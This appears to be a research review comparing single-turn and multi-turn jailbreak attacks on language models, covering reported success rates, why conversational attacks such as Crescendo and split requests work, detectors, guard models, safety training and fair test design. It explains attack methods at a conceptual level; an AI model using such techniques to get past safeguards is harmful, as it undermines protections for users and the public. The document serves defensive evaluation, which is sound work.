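The trained multi-turn attackers succeeded more than 55% of the time on every target, far more often than any single-turn attack, but this comparison leaves out the calls they made during training. The paper's own attacker trained for 130 steps of 32 conversations each, or 4,160 conversations. At a little over three calls per conversation, it made about 13,000 calls to the target before the test. Spread over 414 behaviours, this adds about 32 calls per behaviour, compared with the five that PAIR could make.

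Jailbreak-R1 is also a trained attacker, but the researchers used the released version without training it further on these targets. AutoDAN-Turbo improves with use by collecting strategies, and the researchers limited it to one warm-up round and two further rounds. This kept the number of calls similar in the test but probably weakened the attack. To learn whether a trained single-turn attacker could keep up on gpt-oss-20b, they would have to give one the same 13,000 practice calls.

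They also tested which parts of a successful conversation were needed by removing one earlier exchange at a time, keeping the last message, and having the target answer again. The new reply was still harmful in 52.9% of cases. About half of the earlier exchanges could therefore be removed individually, although removing them all at once might still have broken the attack. Sending only the last message would have shown how often the earlier conversation was unnecessary.

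### One trained attacker, different numbers of turns

*SEMA* also compares both kinds of attack. Its own trained attacker writes all its messages before the conversation starts and cannot react to the replies. The table shows the best result of each kind on 159 HarmBench behaviours, in percent, according to HarmBench's classifier:

| Target | Best of three single-turn attacks | Best of seven earlier multi-turn attacks | SEMA |
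|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.7 (ADV-LLM) | 45.3 (XTeaming) | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 (ADV-LLM) | 34.0 (Crescendo) | 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.7 (FlipAttack) | 62.3 (Jigsaw Puzzle) | 79.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.6 (FlipAttack) | 35.2 (Crescendo) | 39.0 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the best single-turn attack, ADV-LLM, succeeded on about two fewer behaviours than SEMA, a difference well within chance. Both had an advantage on this target, because ADV-LLM was trained on Llama 3 8B, a close relative, and SEMA's attacker was trained on Llama 3.1 8B itself. SEMA had a clearer lead on AdvBench, at 77.2% to 63.7%, but its training used 80% of that list.

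Single-turn attacks also beat the earlier multi-turn attacks by a wide margin on the two smallest models, but this was not a fair test of conversation. The adaptive attacks generated their messages in conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, or with GPT-4o in XTeaming's case, and the researchers then replayed those messages on the other targets, including Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss-20b.

GPT-4.1 mini is the only target that most of the adaptive attacks interacted with directly. Crescendo scored 47.8% on it and XTeaming 44.7%, about the same as FlipAttack, a fixed single-turn method that disguises the text of the request. Jigsaw Puzzle, the best earlier multi-turn attack on GPT-4.1 mini, is not adaptive either. It splits a request into parts by a fixed rule and sends them in separate messages.

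Choosing each side's best attack after seeing the results also favours the multi-turn side, because it had seven attacks to choose from and the single-turn side had three. The gap also depends on the judge. On gpt-oss-20b, FlipAttack succeeded 29.6% of the time and Crescendo 35.2% according to HarmBench's classifier, but the rates were 3.1% and 15.1% with a different language-model judge.

Some of these results disagree sharply with those in *Not All Turns Matter*, even for the same target, the same 159 behaviours and the same judge. On gpt-oss-20b, the two papers report:

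| Attack | *Not All Turns Matter* | *SEMA* |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1, single-turn | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo, multi-turn | 10.7% | 35.2% |
| ActorAttack, multi-turn | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| XTeaming, multi-turn | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Crescendo beats ActorAttack by 21 points in one paper and loses to it by 30 in the other. The papers used different attacker models and settings, and SEMA replayed the conversations. These choices can change a success rate by more than 25 points, so a gap of that size between one single-turn attack and one multi-turn attack is weak evidence of which kind generally succeeds more often.

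*SEMA*'s best evidence on the effect of turns comes from a smaller experiment. The researchers trained the same attacker model, Qwen2.5 3B, with a maximum of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 turns and changed nothing else in the training setup. Against a Qwen2.5 3B target, success increased as the maximum rose to seven turns, then fell at ten. The researchers suspect that an attacker model this small could not reliably write ten good messages.

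SEMA's judge scores only the target's last reply, so a seven-turn attacker has no more chances to record a success than a single-turn attacker, and the objection to AutoAdv does not apply. The single-turn attacker also had its own training, unlike the single-turn attacks in *Not All Turns Matter*, which were not trained on their targets.

The extra success could come from the amount of text rather than the number of turns. The attack's total length also peaked at seven turns, and the researchers suggest that more tokens may help too. They could have tested this by training a single-turn attacker to write one message as long as all seven combined. The target was also a small model, and 66.7% of ADV-LLM's single-turn attacks on it succeeded, so the result may not apply to well-defended models.

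### Many single messages

Best-of-N, a single-turn attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced in December 2024, sends many slightly altered versions of one request, each as a separate message, and succeeds if any of them works. Reddy and colleagues cite success rates of up to 89% for it but did not use it as a control for their own five-turn attack.

According to *Not All Turns Matter*, Yang and colleagues found in *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025) that multi-turn attacks made of direct requests often gain little over repeated sampling of single-turn prompts, and that judging conversations can introduce more errors. The first finding probably does not extend to attacks that build up to a request gradually, since those conversations do more than repeat the request.

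*SEMA* tests how much repeated attempts help attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, using HarmBench. Jailbreak-R1, a single-turn attack, succeeded on 15.1% of behaviours with one attempt and 93.5% with 50. SEMA's multi-turn attacker succeeded on 96.8% with five conversations and 99.7% with 20. On this target, the single-turn attack came close to the multi-turn attacker's five-conversation success rate, but needed ten times as many attempts.

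Comparing the methods by number of attempts is unfair because a conversation contains several messages. Five conversations of up to five turns use at most 25 messages, half of Jailbreak-R1's 50, but each message costs more because the target processes the earlier messages again. With the message lengths and prices used above, querying the target would cost at most 39 cents per behaviour for the five conversations and 53 cents for the 50 single messages. Refusals are shorter than full answers, so the single messages would probably cost less than this, and the two methods might cost about the same.

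The result is less informative about the upper limits of the two methods, because both succeeded on nearly every behaviour. The 3.3-point gap amounts to about five of the 159. A harder target would show more clearly whether the success rate of repeated single messages eventually levels off. The equal-call test on gpt-oss-20b suggests that it might, since PAIR's five messages succeeded on only about 4% of behaviours, but nobody in these studies sent that model 50 single messages per behaviour.

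Repeated attempts also raise the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which matters when interpreting the M2S study because it compared three rewritten prompts with a single replay of each conversation. Song and colleagues replayed the same human conversations, MHJ, up to ten times on newer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 48.8% with one replay to 71.9% with five and 77.5% with ten. On GPT-4.1 mini, the corresponding rates were 40.2%, 50.0% and 55.7%.

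Replaying the unchanged conversations five times added 23 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 10 on GPT-4.1 mini. Llama Guard judged the replies, and a human check of a sample of its verdicts found that it had labeled at most 2.4% of harmless replies as harmful for either model. The M2S study used different models and a different number of attempts, but these gains are large enough that three replays could plausibly have matched most of the advantage it reported for rewriting.

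Llama Guard was much less reliable on two other targets, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Qwen3 8B. It labeled as harmful 60% and 56%, respectively, of the replies that people judged harmless, so attack success rates based on its labels over many attempts are of little use for these models.

### Where single messages keep up

Single-turn attacks can match multi-turn attacks on small open models with ordinary safety tuning. In both *Not All Turns Matter* and *SEMA*, single-turn attacks did as well as or better than every untrained multi-turn attack on Llama 3.1 8B, and they also used fewer resources in the closest comparison. A tester who only wants to know whether such a model can be jailbroken has little reason to start with a multi-turn attack.

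Single-turn attacks succeed less often than multi-turn attacks on gpt-oss-20b, at least when each attacker has only about five messages. The best multi-turn attack did better in both papers, but the size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the attack and the judge. Against GPT-4.1 mini, trained multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often with one attempt, but single-turn attacks had nearly caught up at 50 attempts.

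These studies do not show which kind of attack succeeds more often against the most capable models, because they tested only multi-turn attacks on them. *Not All Turns Matter* reports that its trained attacker succeeded on 77.8% of HarmBench behaviours against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Song and colleagues report success rates of up to 54.9% against GPT-5 for a new set of conversations. Results from gpt-oss-20b might carry over to other well-defended models, but one model cannot establish a pattern. Newer models may also resist both kinds of attack, as Crescendo rarely worked on GPT-6 Astra.

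The table lists the direct comparisons in this report, with the fairest first.

| Comparison | Result | How fair was it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Not All Turns Matter*, PAIR against an untrained conversational attacker | Conversation far ahead on gpt-oss-20b, ahead on Qwen2.5 7B, slightly behind on Llama 3.1 8B | Good: up to five messages each and the same judge, but different instructions |
| *SEMA*, one attacker trained with different turn limits | Success rose up to seven turns and fell at ten | Good: same training and one scored reply, but longer attacks and a weak target |
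| *Not All Turns Matter*, all untrained multi-turn attacks | Best single-turn attack ahead on two targets, far behind on gpt-oss-20b | Fair: similar numbers of calls, but stronger attacker models for the conversations |
| *SEMA*, repeated attempts on GPT-4.1 mini | 96.8% with five conversations, 93.5% with 50 single messages | Fair: costs can be compared, but both were close to 100% |
| Ha and colleagues, one rewritten prompt against one replay | Less than 2 points apart on average | Fair for replays, but not a test against live conversations |
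| *SEMA*, earlier attacks with one attempt | Single-turn ahead on two small models, behind on the other two | Weak: most conversations were replays of messages written for another model |
| Song and colleagues, 50 new requests | Conversations ahead by 3 to 13 points | Weak: the single-turn side used plain requests without a jailbreak |
| Reddy and colleagues, five turns against one | 86% against 35% | Poor: five tries against one |
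| Song and colleagues, categories with the lowest single-turn success | Conversations ahead by up to 44.8 points | Poor: selected categories and selected conversations |
| Li and colleagues, people against programs | People ahead by 20 to 65 points | Poor as a test of turns: people and programs also differed in skill, time and feedback |

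## Why can a model refuse a direct request and still fail in a conversation?

Bullwinkel and colleagues picked ten harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refuses when a user asks directly. RR, the version of that model with circuit breakers, refuses them too. Automated Crescendo conversations got answers to the same requests in 64.2% of runs on the ordinary model and 54.2% on RR. Results like this have four main explanations, and each suggests a different repair.

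One explanation is that developers do most safety tuning with short, single-turn examples, so the model learns to refuse only requests that resemble them. *AMT-X* links long conversations to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, where a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered. A second explanation is that the attacker divides the request among messages that look harmless separately. A third is that the model has already written part of the answer, so it is more likely to continue than to stop. A fourth is that more turns give the attacker more chances and more feedback, which would help even if the model had no special weakness in conversation.

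Flattening helps to separate these, since it removes the model's replies but keeps the user's messages.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it means if a flattened attack still works |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | Safety training on conversations helps more than ordinary single-turn training | Very little, because a long list of messages is also unlike most training examples |
| Scattered intent | No single message gives the attack away | The model misses the intent even with all the messages side by side |
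| Own replies | Removing the replies weakens the attack | The replies were unnecessary for that attack |
| Extra attempts | Fresh single-turn attempts, with the same feedback, work as often | Once someone has found the right messages, one attempt is enough |

In the M2S study, flattened prompts, which combine the attacker's messages into one and leave out the model's replies, succeeded about as often as replayed conversations when each had one attempt. For many of those attacks, this counts against the explanation that the model's own earlier replies led it to comply. However, the flattened prompts drew fewer top-scoring answers, so the replies may still help an attacker get detail. The flattened prompts also benefited indirectly from the original replies, because the red teamers had used those replies to decide what to write next.

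Splitting a request across several messages hides it only from a filter that reads one message at a time. The target model processes every earlier message at each turn, so if the split request works on the model itself, the model must be failing to combine information it already has.

### Build-up or more attempts?

*TRACE* proves that extra attempts alone can make a model look much weaker in conversation. It applies the formula for repeated attempts, counting each turn as one attempt. If each turn has at least a 5% chance of drawing a harmful reply when no earlier turn has done so, the model fails in at least 40% of ten-turn conversations, even if its defences don't weaken during the conversation.

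Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced the XTeaming attack in *X-Teaming* and tested it on a version of Llama 3 8B that already had some multi-turn safety training, using ten plans per behaviour. The attack succeeded on 19.5% of behaviours with a limit of two turns, 92.7% with eight and 87.8% with ten. Any harmful reply counted as a success, so longer conversations gave the attack more chances.

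If each pair of turns had the same 19.5% chance of success, eight turns would have succeeded on 1 − (1 − 0.195)^4 = 58% of behaviours. The expected figure would be even lower if some behaviours were harder than others. The actual figure was 92.7%, which suggests that later turns contribute more than earlier ones, as they would if the attacker used earlier turns to set up later ones. But the attacker also has more feedback by then, and stopping after two turns may cut off a plan that needed more. The percentages are consistent with a list of only 41 behaviours, so the drop from eight turns to ten would be a difference of two behaviours.

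Starting over with new plans also helped. With seven turns, raising the number of plans from ten to forty increased the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. Build-up within a conversation and extra attempts probably both contribute to this attack's success.

*Not All Turns Matter* gives further evidence of build-up. The study used a guard model to label each attacking message as safe, controversial or unsafe. Successful attacks usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed attacks either asked for too much too early or stayed harmless until the end.

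Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. This may partly explain why single-turn attacks, which put the harmful request in the first message, did so badly on gpt-oss-20b.

An earlier exchange can even protect the target. When the researchers removed one exchange from a conversation where the attack had failed and had the target answer the last message again, the new reply was harmful 5.9% of the time. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the target's output varies between runs.

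### What happens inside the model

RR's training suggests why it might miss a multi-turn attack. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Its developers gave RR examples of harmful requests and replies, each a single exchange, and trained it to represent those replies differently from the original model. The training penalty for each token is

max(0, cos(v_old, v_new))

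where v_old is the original model's vector for the token, v_new is RR's, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. The penalty reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles, which breaks up the harmful answer. If a harmful reply late in a conversation produces vectors unlike those in the training examples, RR may have learned nothing that would disrupt it.

RR's developers reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on it, while Bullwinkel and colleagues reported 54.2% for Crescendo. These figures are not directly comparable because the two teams used different requests and judges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed Crescendo ten turns and ten chances to back up. Crescendo's success also varied greatly between requests. With circuit breakers, it fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one request but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another. Bullwinkel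 and colleagues planned 20 runs per request, but some of the percentages are impossible with 20, so they must have left some runs out.

To see how the model represents harmful replies, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the vectors of harmful replies from those of harmless ones. They trained it on 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind, and it classified more than 99% of the test vectors correctly. That figure may be too high, because the team seems to have split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and test sets.

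For each of the five Crescendo attacks they had carried out by hand, they then kept the final harmful reply fixed and changed how much of the earlier conversation came before it, so any change in the probe's labels came from the context. With more of the conversation included, the probe labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange.

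Three variations help to separate the explanations:

| What came before the final reply | Share of its tokens labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation in a single user message, including the model's replies | Almost the same as in the real conversation |
| The conversation with the model's earlier replies blocked from view | Higher in some attacks, little changed in others |
| Only the plain harmful request | Much higher in every attack |

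The model's own replies might lead it to comply in two ways. It might stay consistent with text labeled as its own, but this looks unlikely here because presenting the replies as the user's text made almost no difference. Alternatively, the text of the replies might make the topic seem harmless, whoever wrote it. The blocked-replies test supports this second explanation for some of the attacks. In the others, the user's messages seem to have been enough, which agrees with the M2S results.

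The probe results are also consistent with the training gap, but they are weaker evidence than the success rates. All five attacks succeeded, so there are no failed attacks to compare them with, and we can't tell whether a lower harmfulness reading makes an attack work. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned something other than harm. A difference in style between a history lesson and a set of instructions might be enough to change the reading. They also studied only Crescendo, on two closely related models.

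### Can the user's messages give the attack away?

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested the scattered-intent explanation more directly, by trying to detect attacks from the user's messages alone. They adapted GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. It adds the word "Sure" after a prompt and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that reply more likely. Openly harmful prompts tend to give gradients that point in a similar direction. The score for a prompt x is

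score(x) = cos(gradient for x, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

To score a conversation, the researchers slid a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each window, and kept the highest score. A window of one message means each message is scored separately. They also tried joining all the messages and scoring them together.

They report the results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The attacks were the 537 conversations in MHJ and 149 successful Crescendo conversations. The harmless set was 2,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, matched in length to those in MHJ.

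| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector found human attacks best when it read one message at a time. Many of those attacks must therefore contain at least one message that looks suspicious on its own, so their intent was not fully spread across the conversation. Adding the surrounding messages made detection worse, probably because harmless text diluted the signal. On Qwen, the detector barely worked and did best with all the messages together.

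Crescendo fits the scattered-intent explanation much better. Another 51 Crescendo runs crashed, and the researchers used the plain harmful request in place of each missing conversation. Including these requests raised the one-message AUC from 0.50 to 0.59, which implies an AUC of about 0.83 for the plain requests alone. So the same detector could identify direct requests fairly well but not Crescendo conversations.

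Conversation length can partly explain the Crescendo scores below 0.5. Successful Crescendo attacks averaged about three user messages, while the harmless conversations were longer because their length was matched to MHJ. When a conversation is scored by its highest-scoring window, a longer conversation has more chances to score high. If every message were equally suspicious, a three-message attack would outscore a six-message chat only a third of the time. This effect cannot explain the 0.32 for joined messages, because each conversation then gets only one score, though total length may also affect that score.

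The detector would also raise many false alarms. Sheta and colleagues first tested it against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, and its AUC was 0.98. But the cut-off that flagged 8.7% of those conversations flagged 90.9% of real ones. With a cut-off that flagged only 10% of real conversations, the detector's best setting caught 50.8% of the MHJ attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, that would mean nearly 200 false alarms for each attack caught.

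Llama Guard 3 did worse than chance on both kinds of attack when given only the user's messages. Its developers designed it to process the model's replies as well, and in a Crescendo attack the harmful content usually appears first in those replies. Safety training doesn't have this limitation because it can teach the model to stop while writing the reply.

### From single-turn training to conversations

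If the training gap were only a shortage of conversations in the data, single-turn training should do little for multi-turn safety. Results for most of the single-turn methods tested in *TRACE* fit this prediction. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a bad one, and then ran seven multi-turn attacks on it. Before training, the attacks had an average success rate of 59.9%. DPO, a standard way to train a model to prefer one reply over another, reduced the rate only to 58.9%, and five of the seven existing methods increased it.

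Their own method used the same 400 examples and reduced the average to 27.1%. It also cut the success of GCG, a single-turn attack that adds optimised text to a request, from 18.6% to 3.3%. The method gives more weight to the parts of a safe reply that lead towards refusal. At selected points in the bad reply, it trains against likely harmful alternatives as well as the exact words. Different conversations often end in similar harmful answers, so training the model not to write those answers might protect it however the attacker leads up to them.

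*TRACE* also sets out when this should work. Let B be the risk that the untrained model would run in the conversations used to attack the trained one, and ρ the share of that risk covered by training examples with the same harmful intent. At those examples, training divides the probability of a harmful next word by at least e^Δ. Moving from the example to the conversation changes that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and L is any risk that training adds elsewhere. Then

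risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

Suppose training divides the probability by 10 and a conversation can change it by a factor of 2. The covered risk then falls to at most 2 × 2 / 10 = 40% of what it was. If the examples cover 80% of the risk, the total is at most 52% of B, plus L. The formula's conditions are sufficient for transfer, but real models may not meet them.

The training also made the model wrongly refuse more harmless requests. XSTest, a standard test for this, includes harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.5% of its harmless questions before training and 17.2% afterwards. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2%, with an average attack success rate of 31.3%. With W-DOOR, an existing method, the model refused a similar 11.8%, but the attack success rate was 59.3%. The improvement therefore can't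 come only from making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

The results need independent replication. The before-training figures for Qwen3.5 27B match those for Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places on all seven multi-turn attacks, which is almost certainly a copying error. Several results for existing methods are also identical on two other models. The Llama comparison does not depend on those figures, but the duplicated figures make the paper's wider claims less reliable. Even after training, XTeaming succeeded 76.7% of the time on Qwen3.5 9B.

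If the Llama result holds up, single-turn training data can protect a model in conversation, and the usual problem may be what the model learns from that data.

### From conversations to single-turn attacks

To test training on conversations, Rahman and colleagues generated 30,000 attacks with XTeaming, replaced the harmful replies with refusals, and released the result as XGuard-Train. They then trained two models on general instruction data, with or without 14,000 of these conversations. The single-turn attacks in the table come from WildGuard, a set of test prompts, and all figures are percentages.

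| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with | Qwen2.5 7B, without | Qwen2.5 7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTeaming, multi-turn | 80.5 | 52.2 | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| ActorAttack, multi-turn | 44.0 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 18.2 |
| WildGuard, single-turn | 25.8 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| XSTest errors | 24.0 | 28.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |

The safety conversations made XTeaming much less successful but hardly affected the single-turn attacks. XSTest errors rose slightly on one model and fell slightly on the other. The error rate may also count failures to refuse harmful questions, so it may not measure over-refusal alone.

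The 52.2% for Llama understates the benefit of training, because the researchers tested it with a stronger version of XTeaming than they used for the 80.5%. The paper's text gives 22.6% where its table gives 52.2%, and the lower figure probably comes from the weaker version.

Safety training on conversations from one multi-turn attack does not reliably protect a model against another. Training Qwen on SafeMTData, an earlier set of safety conversations built from ActorAttack, cut ActorAttack's success from 21.4% to 8.8% but left XTeaming's at 77.4%. A model can evidently learn to resist one attack's style without learning to resist multi-turn attacks in general, so the gap in training is not only a lack of multi-turn examples.

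In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to give safer replies at risky points in the middle of a conversation as well as at the end. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of their own attack, MUSE-A, from 36% to 1.5%, and that of ActorAttack from 14% to 1%. On Qwen2.5 7B, MUSE-A's success rate fell only from 78.5% to 47.5%. ActorAttack's fell from 57% to 14.5%, while ordinary DPO reduced it only to 38.5%. Intervening earlier therefore seems to help against some attacks.

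They also found that the training gave some protection against single-turn attacks, although the training data contained no single-turn examples. An attack that mixes languages succeeded 80.0% of the time on Llama 3 8B before training and 42.5% afterwards. This disagrees with the nearly flat WildGuard results, but the two papers used different models, training methods and attacks. Yan and colleagues' main tests of helpfulness use exam questions and general chat, so they do not show how often the trained model refuses harmless requests that sound suspicious.

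None of these studies tests transfer in both directions. *TRACE* trains only on single turns, while Rahman and colleagues and Yan and colleagues add only conversations to the training data. A two-way test would use the same method, harmful requests and amount of text to train two copies of one model, one on single-turn examples and the other on conversations. Testing both copies on both kinds of attack would show whether training on one kind protects against the other. Without such a test, a difference between two papers' results could come from the training method as easily as from the number of turns.

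### Guard models trained on flattened conversations

A guard model can also learn from conversations, and flattening them first greatly reduces the number of tokens it has to process. Kim trained three guard models on 779 conversations, about half of them attacks, using only the user's messages, rewritten in the M2S list formats. The flattened training text came to 169,000 tokens, compared with 15.7 million for the full conversations, which the guard had to process again at every turn. Checking a new conversation took about 173 tokens instead of more than 3,000.

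Detection usually got worse. These are the percentages of attacks that the guards caught in SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks:

| Guard model | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Only one of the nine combinations improved on full conversations. Kim presents it as the best configuration, but the same guard caught only 33.6% when numbers replaced the bullets. A guard that had learned to recognise harmful intent should not depend so heavily on punctuation. The successful combination also used different random seeds from the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

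Qwen3Guard may also have raised many false alarms while reaching 93.8%, because the SafeDialBench test measured only how many attacks each guard caught. A guard that flagged everything would score 100%. In a separate test, Kim checked for false alarms on 93 harmless conversations, and a version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged one or two. There is no false-alarm figure for Qwen3Guard, and Kim did not test any of the guards on single-turn attacks.

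## How should safety training be tested, given both kinds of attack?

When a developer tests whether new safety tuning has made a model harder to misuse, a successful attack is easy to interpret, whatever it cost. If a fixed list of single prompts breaks the new model on 30% of behaviours, the developer has more work to do and needn't hire red teamers to confirm it. A low success rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model is safe or that the test was weak.

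### What a low success rate shows

A low single-turn ASR shows that the tested prompts rarely work on the model within the allowed attempts. People may still succeed through multi-turn conversation, as they did against RR, and more attempts of the same kind may also succeed, as Jailbreak-R1's did on GPT-4.1 mini.

A low ASR on replayed conversations shows that the old user messages no longer work when a tester sends them unchanged. The model may have learned to recognise where such conversations lead, as the developer hopes. But its replies may also differ so much from the original ones that the next user message makes no sense, or the developer may have trained it on those conversations.

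A tester can partly separate these explanations by having an attacker model keep the original plan but reword each old message to fit the new reply. If the attacks work again, the mismatch between the old messages and the new replies was hiding a weakness that a live attacker could use. If they fail, the tester still needs to try conversations that the developer has never trained on.

The success rate of either kind of attack can also fall because the model has started to refuse harmless requests. A test of safety tuning therefore also needs harmless requests on the same subjects, run on the same version of the model.

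### Why old jailbreaks lose their value

A developer can run the same fixed set of attacks on every version of a model and compare the results. Ulurmak and Kurban contrast this with open-ended red teaming, in which the attacks change as people discover new ones. The fixed set lets a developer estimate how often a model fails on a stated list. Red teaming is better at finding unknown failures, but testers can't estimate how common those failures are unless they also sample behaviours systematically.

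Developers can easily train against a fixed set of attacks by adding them to the training data with refusals as the replies. This is a sensible way to repair a known weakness, but afterwards, testing with the same attacks mostly shows whether the repair worked. For example, a tester with only old ActorAttack conversations would have missed that Rahman and colleagues' Qwen model was still highly vulnerable to XTeaming.

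Using a test to choose between versions of a model can also distort the score, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer tries ten versions on 200 prompts, and each version has a true failure rate of 5%. If their scores vary independently, the lowest measured failure rate will average less than 3%. The developer then needs fresh prompts to measure the chosen version.

Mathematics testing offers one way to detect this problem. Ulurmak and Kurban describe how Scale AI wrote new school-level questions to match an existing public test in style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, which suggested that they had seen the old ones or close copies. A jailbreak tester could write new conversations to match a public set such as MHJ and run both sets on the same model. A much higher ASR on the new set would suggest that the developer had fixed the model's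 responses to particular conversations rather than the weakness behind them.

Replacing the whole test set each time would make it impossible to track progress. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable core with new items that developers haven't seen. Publishing the items after the test lets outsiders inspect them, but keeping them private makes them useful for longer.

Testing a defence on new attacks of a known kind doesn't show what happens when an attacker responds to that defence. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask for two further tests of any defence, one using attacks held back from its development and one using an adaptive attacker that targets the finished model. The first shows whether the defence generalises within a known range of attacks, and the second may find a route that the defence has created or left open.

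### Comparable groups of attacks

A test of both kinds of attack should run every automated attack on the same behaviours, against the same frozen version of the model, with the same judge. It needs the following groups, or arms:

| Arm | What the attacker does | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One single-turn attempt | Sends one jailbreak prompt | The least effort that works |
| Repeated single-turn attempts | Sends up to ten prompts, each in a new conversation, after reading the earlier replies | The value of more tries and feedback |
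| Adaptive multi-turn attack | Sends up to ten messages in one conversation | The value of the target also having the earlier exchange |
| Replayed conversation | Sends old user messages one at a time | Whether known conversations still work |
| Flattened conversation | Sends the same old messages in one prompt | Whether the separate turns matter |
| People | Work in a chat window for a fixed time | What the programs miss |

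The first two arms can share a run, because the first of the ten prompts also serves as the single attempt. The second and third arms should use the same attacker model, and the tester should put equal effort into its instructions for each. If the tester trains the attacker for conversations, the single-turn attacker should get the same number of practice calls to the target.

Zhang and colleagues say that a fair budget has to limit turns, retries, exchanges with the target, and the number of separate strategies an attack may try. A tester also has to decide whether, after a refusal, the attacker continues with the refusal in the history, returns to an earlier point in the conversation, or starts again. This choice changes the target's input even when the number of messages stays the same.

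The replayed and flattened arms need a conversation for every behaviour. If testers choose only behaviours for which a conversation once worked, the list will favour multi-turn attacks. They can avoid this by saving the best conversation for each behaviour from the previous model's test, even if it failed. These conversations should be kept out of the training data. The replayed and flattened versions should each get one attempt, because the M2S study's headline gain came largely from comparing three attempts with one.

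Testers should draw a random sample of behaviours for human attackers to try before seeing any results. They may also want people to try the behaviours that no automated attack elicited, which is a good way to find new attacks. But they should count those results separately, because those behaviours were chosen for being difficult.

Developers should run the whole test twice, once on the model alone and once with the guard models and other protections that customers get. The first run measures safety tuning, and the second measures the product, which may be much safer than the model alone.

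### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs automated attacks on 200 behaviours and draws 40 of them for people to test. One person spends up to 30 minutes on each of the 40, which takes at most 20 hours in total. The results in this example are invented.

At the message lengths and Claude Opus 4.7 prices used earlier, the repeated single-turn arm would cost at most $69 and the adaptive multi-turn arm at most $91. Replaying one five-message conversation per behaviour would add about $19, and flattening those conversations would add about $5. The automated arms would therefore cost about $180 in tokens. The 20 hours of human work would cost $400 at bounty rates, or $2,000 to $5,000 at the professional rates assumed earlier, not counting time to check replies.

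Suppose first that the model is well defended and the people break none of the 40 behaviours. If the true success rate for such people in 30 minutes is p, and the behaviours are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

People who could break about 7% of behaviours would still fail on every behaviour in one test out of 20, so 7.2% is the one-sided 95% upper limit on their success rate. No successes on 200 behaviours would lower the limit to 1.5%. To bring the human limit under 1%, people would have to try 299 behaviours and break none, which would take about 150 hours.

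The limit accounts only for the tester's random choice of behaviours. If one person makes all 40 attempts, that person's blind spots affect every result, so the tester should spread the work over several people. The calculation also doesn't predict the results of spending an hour per behaviour instead of half an hour.

Now suppose the tester tries a weaker model. Repeated single-turn attempts break 30 of the 200 behaviours (15%), and adaptive conversations break 44 (22%). If we treat the two results as coming from separate lists, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which is too often to be confident that conversations are better.

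But both attacks faced the same behaviours, so the tester can compare them one behaviour at a time:

| | Conversation succeeded | Conversation failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn attempts succeeded** | 24 | 6 |
| **Single-turn attempts failed** | 20 | 150 |

The 174 behaviours where the two attacks had the same outcome don't favour either. If the attacks were equally good, each of the other 26 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6, in either direction, is

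2 × [C(26, 20) + C(26, 21) + … + C(26, 26)] / 2^26 = 0.009

where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k behaviours out of 26. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. A difference that looked doubtful is now unlikely to be chance, and the plausible range for the advantage of conversation is about 2 to 12 percentage points.

Pairing doesn't always make a difference clearer. With the same totals of 30 and 44, the attacks might have shared only 5 successes, with 25 achieved only by single-turn attempts and 39 only by conversation. The chance of a split that uneven is about 10%. But the two attacks together would then have broken 69 behaviours instead of 50, so a tester who dropped either one would miss far more.

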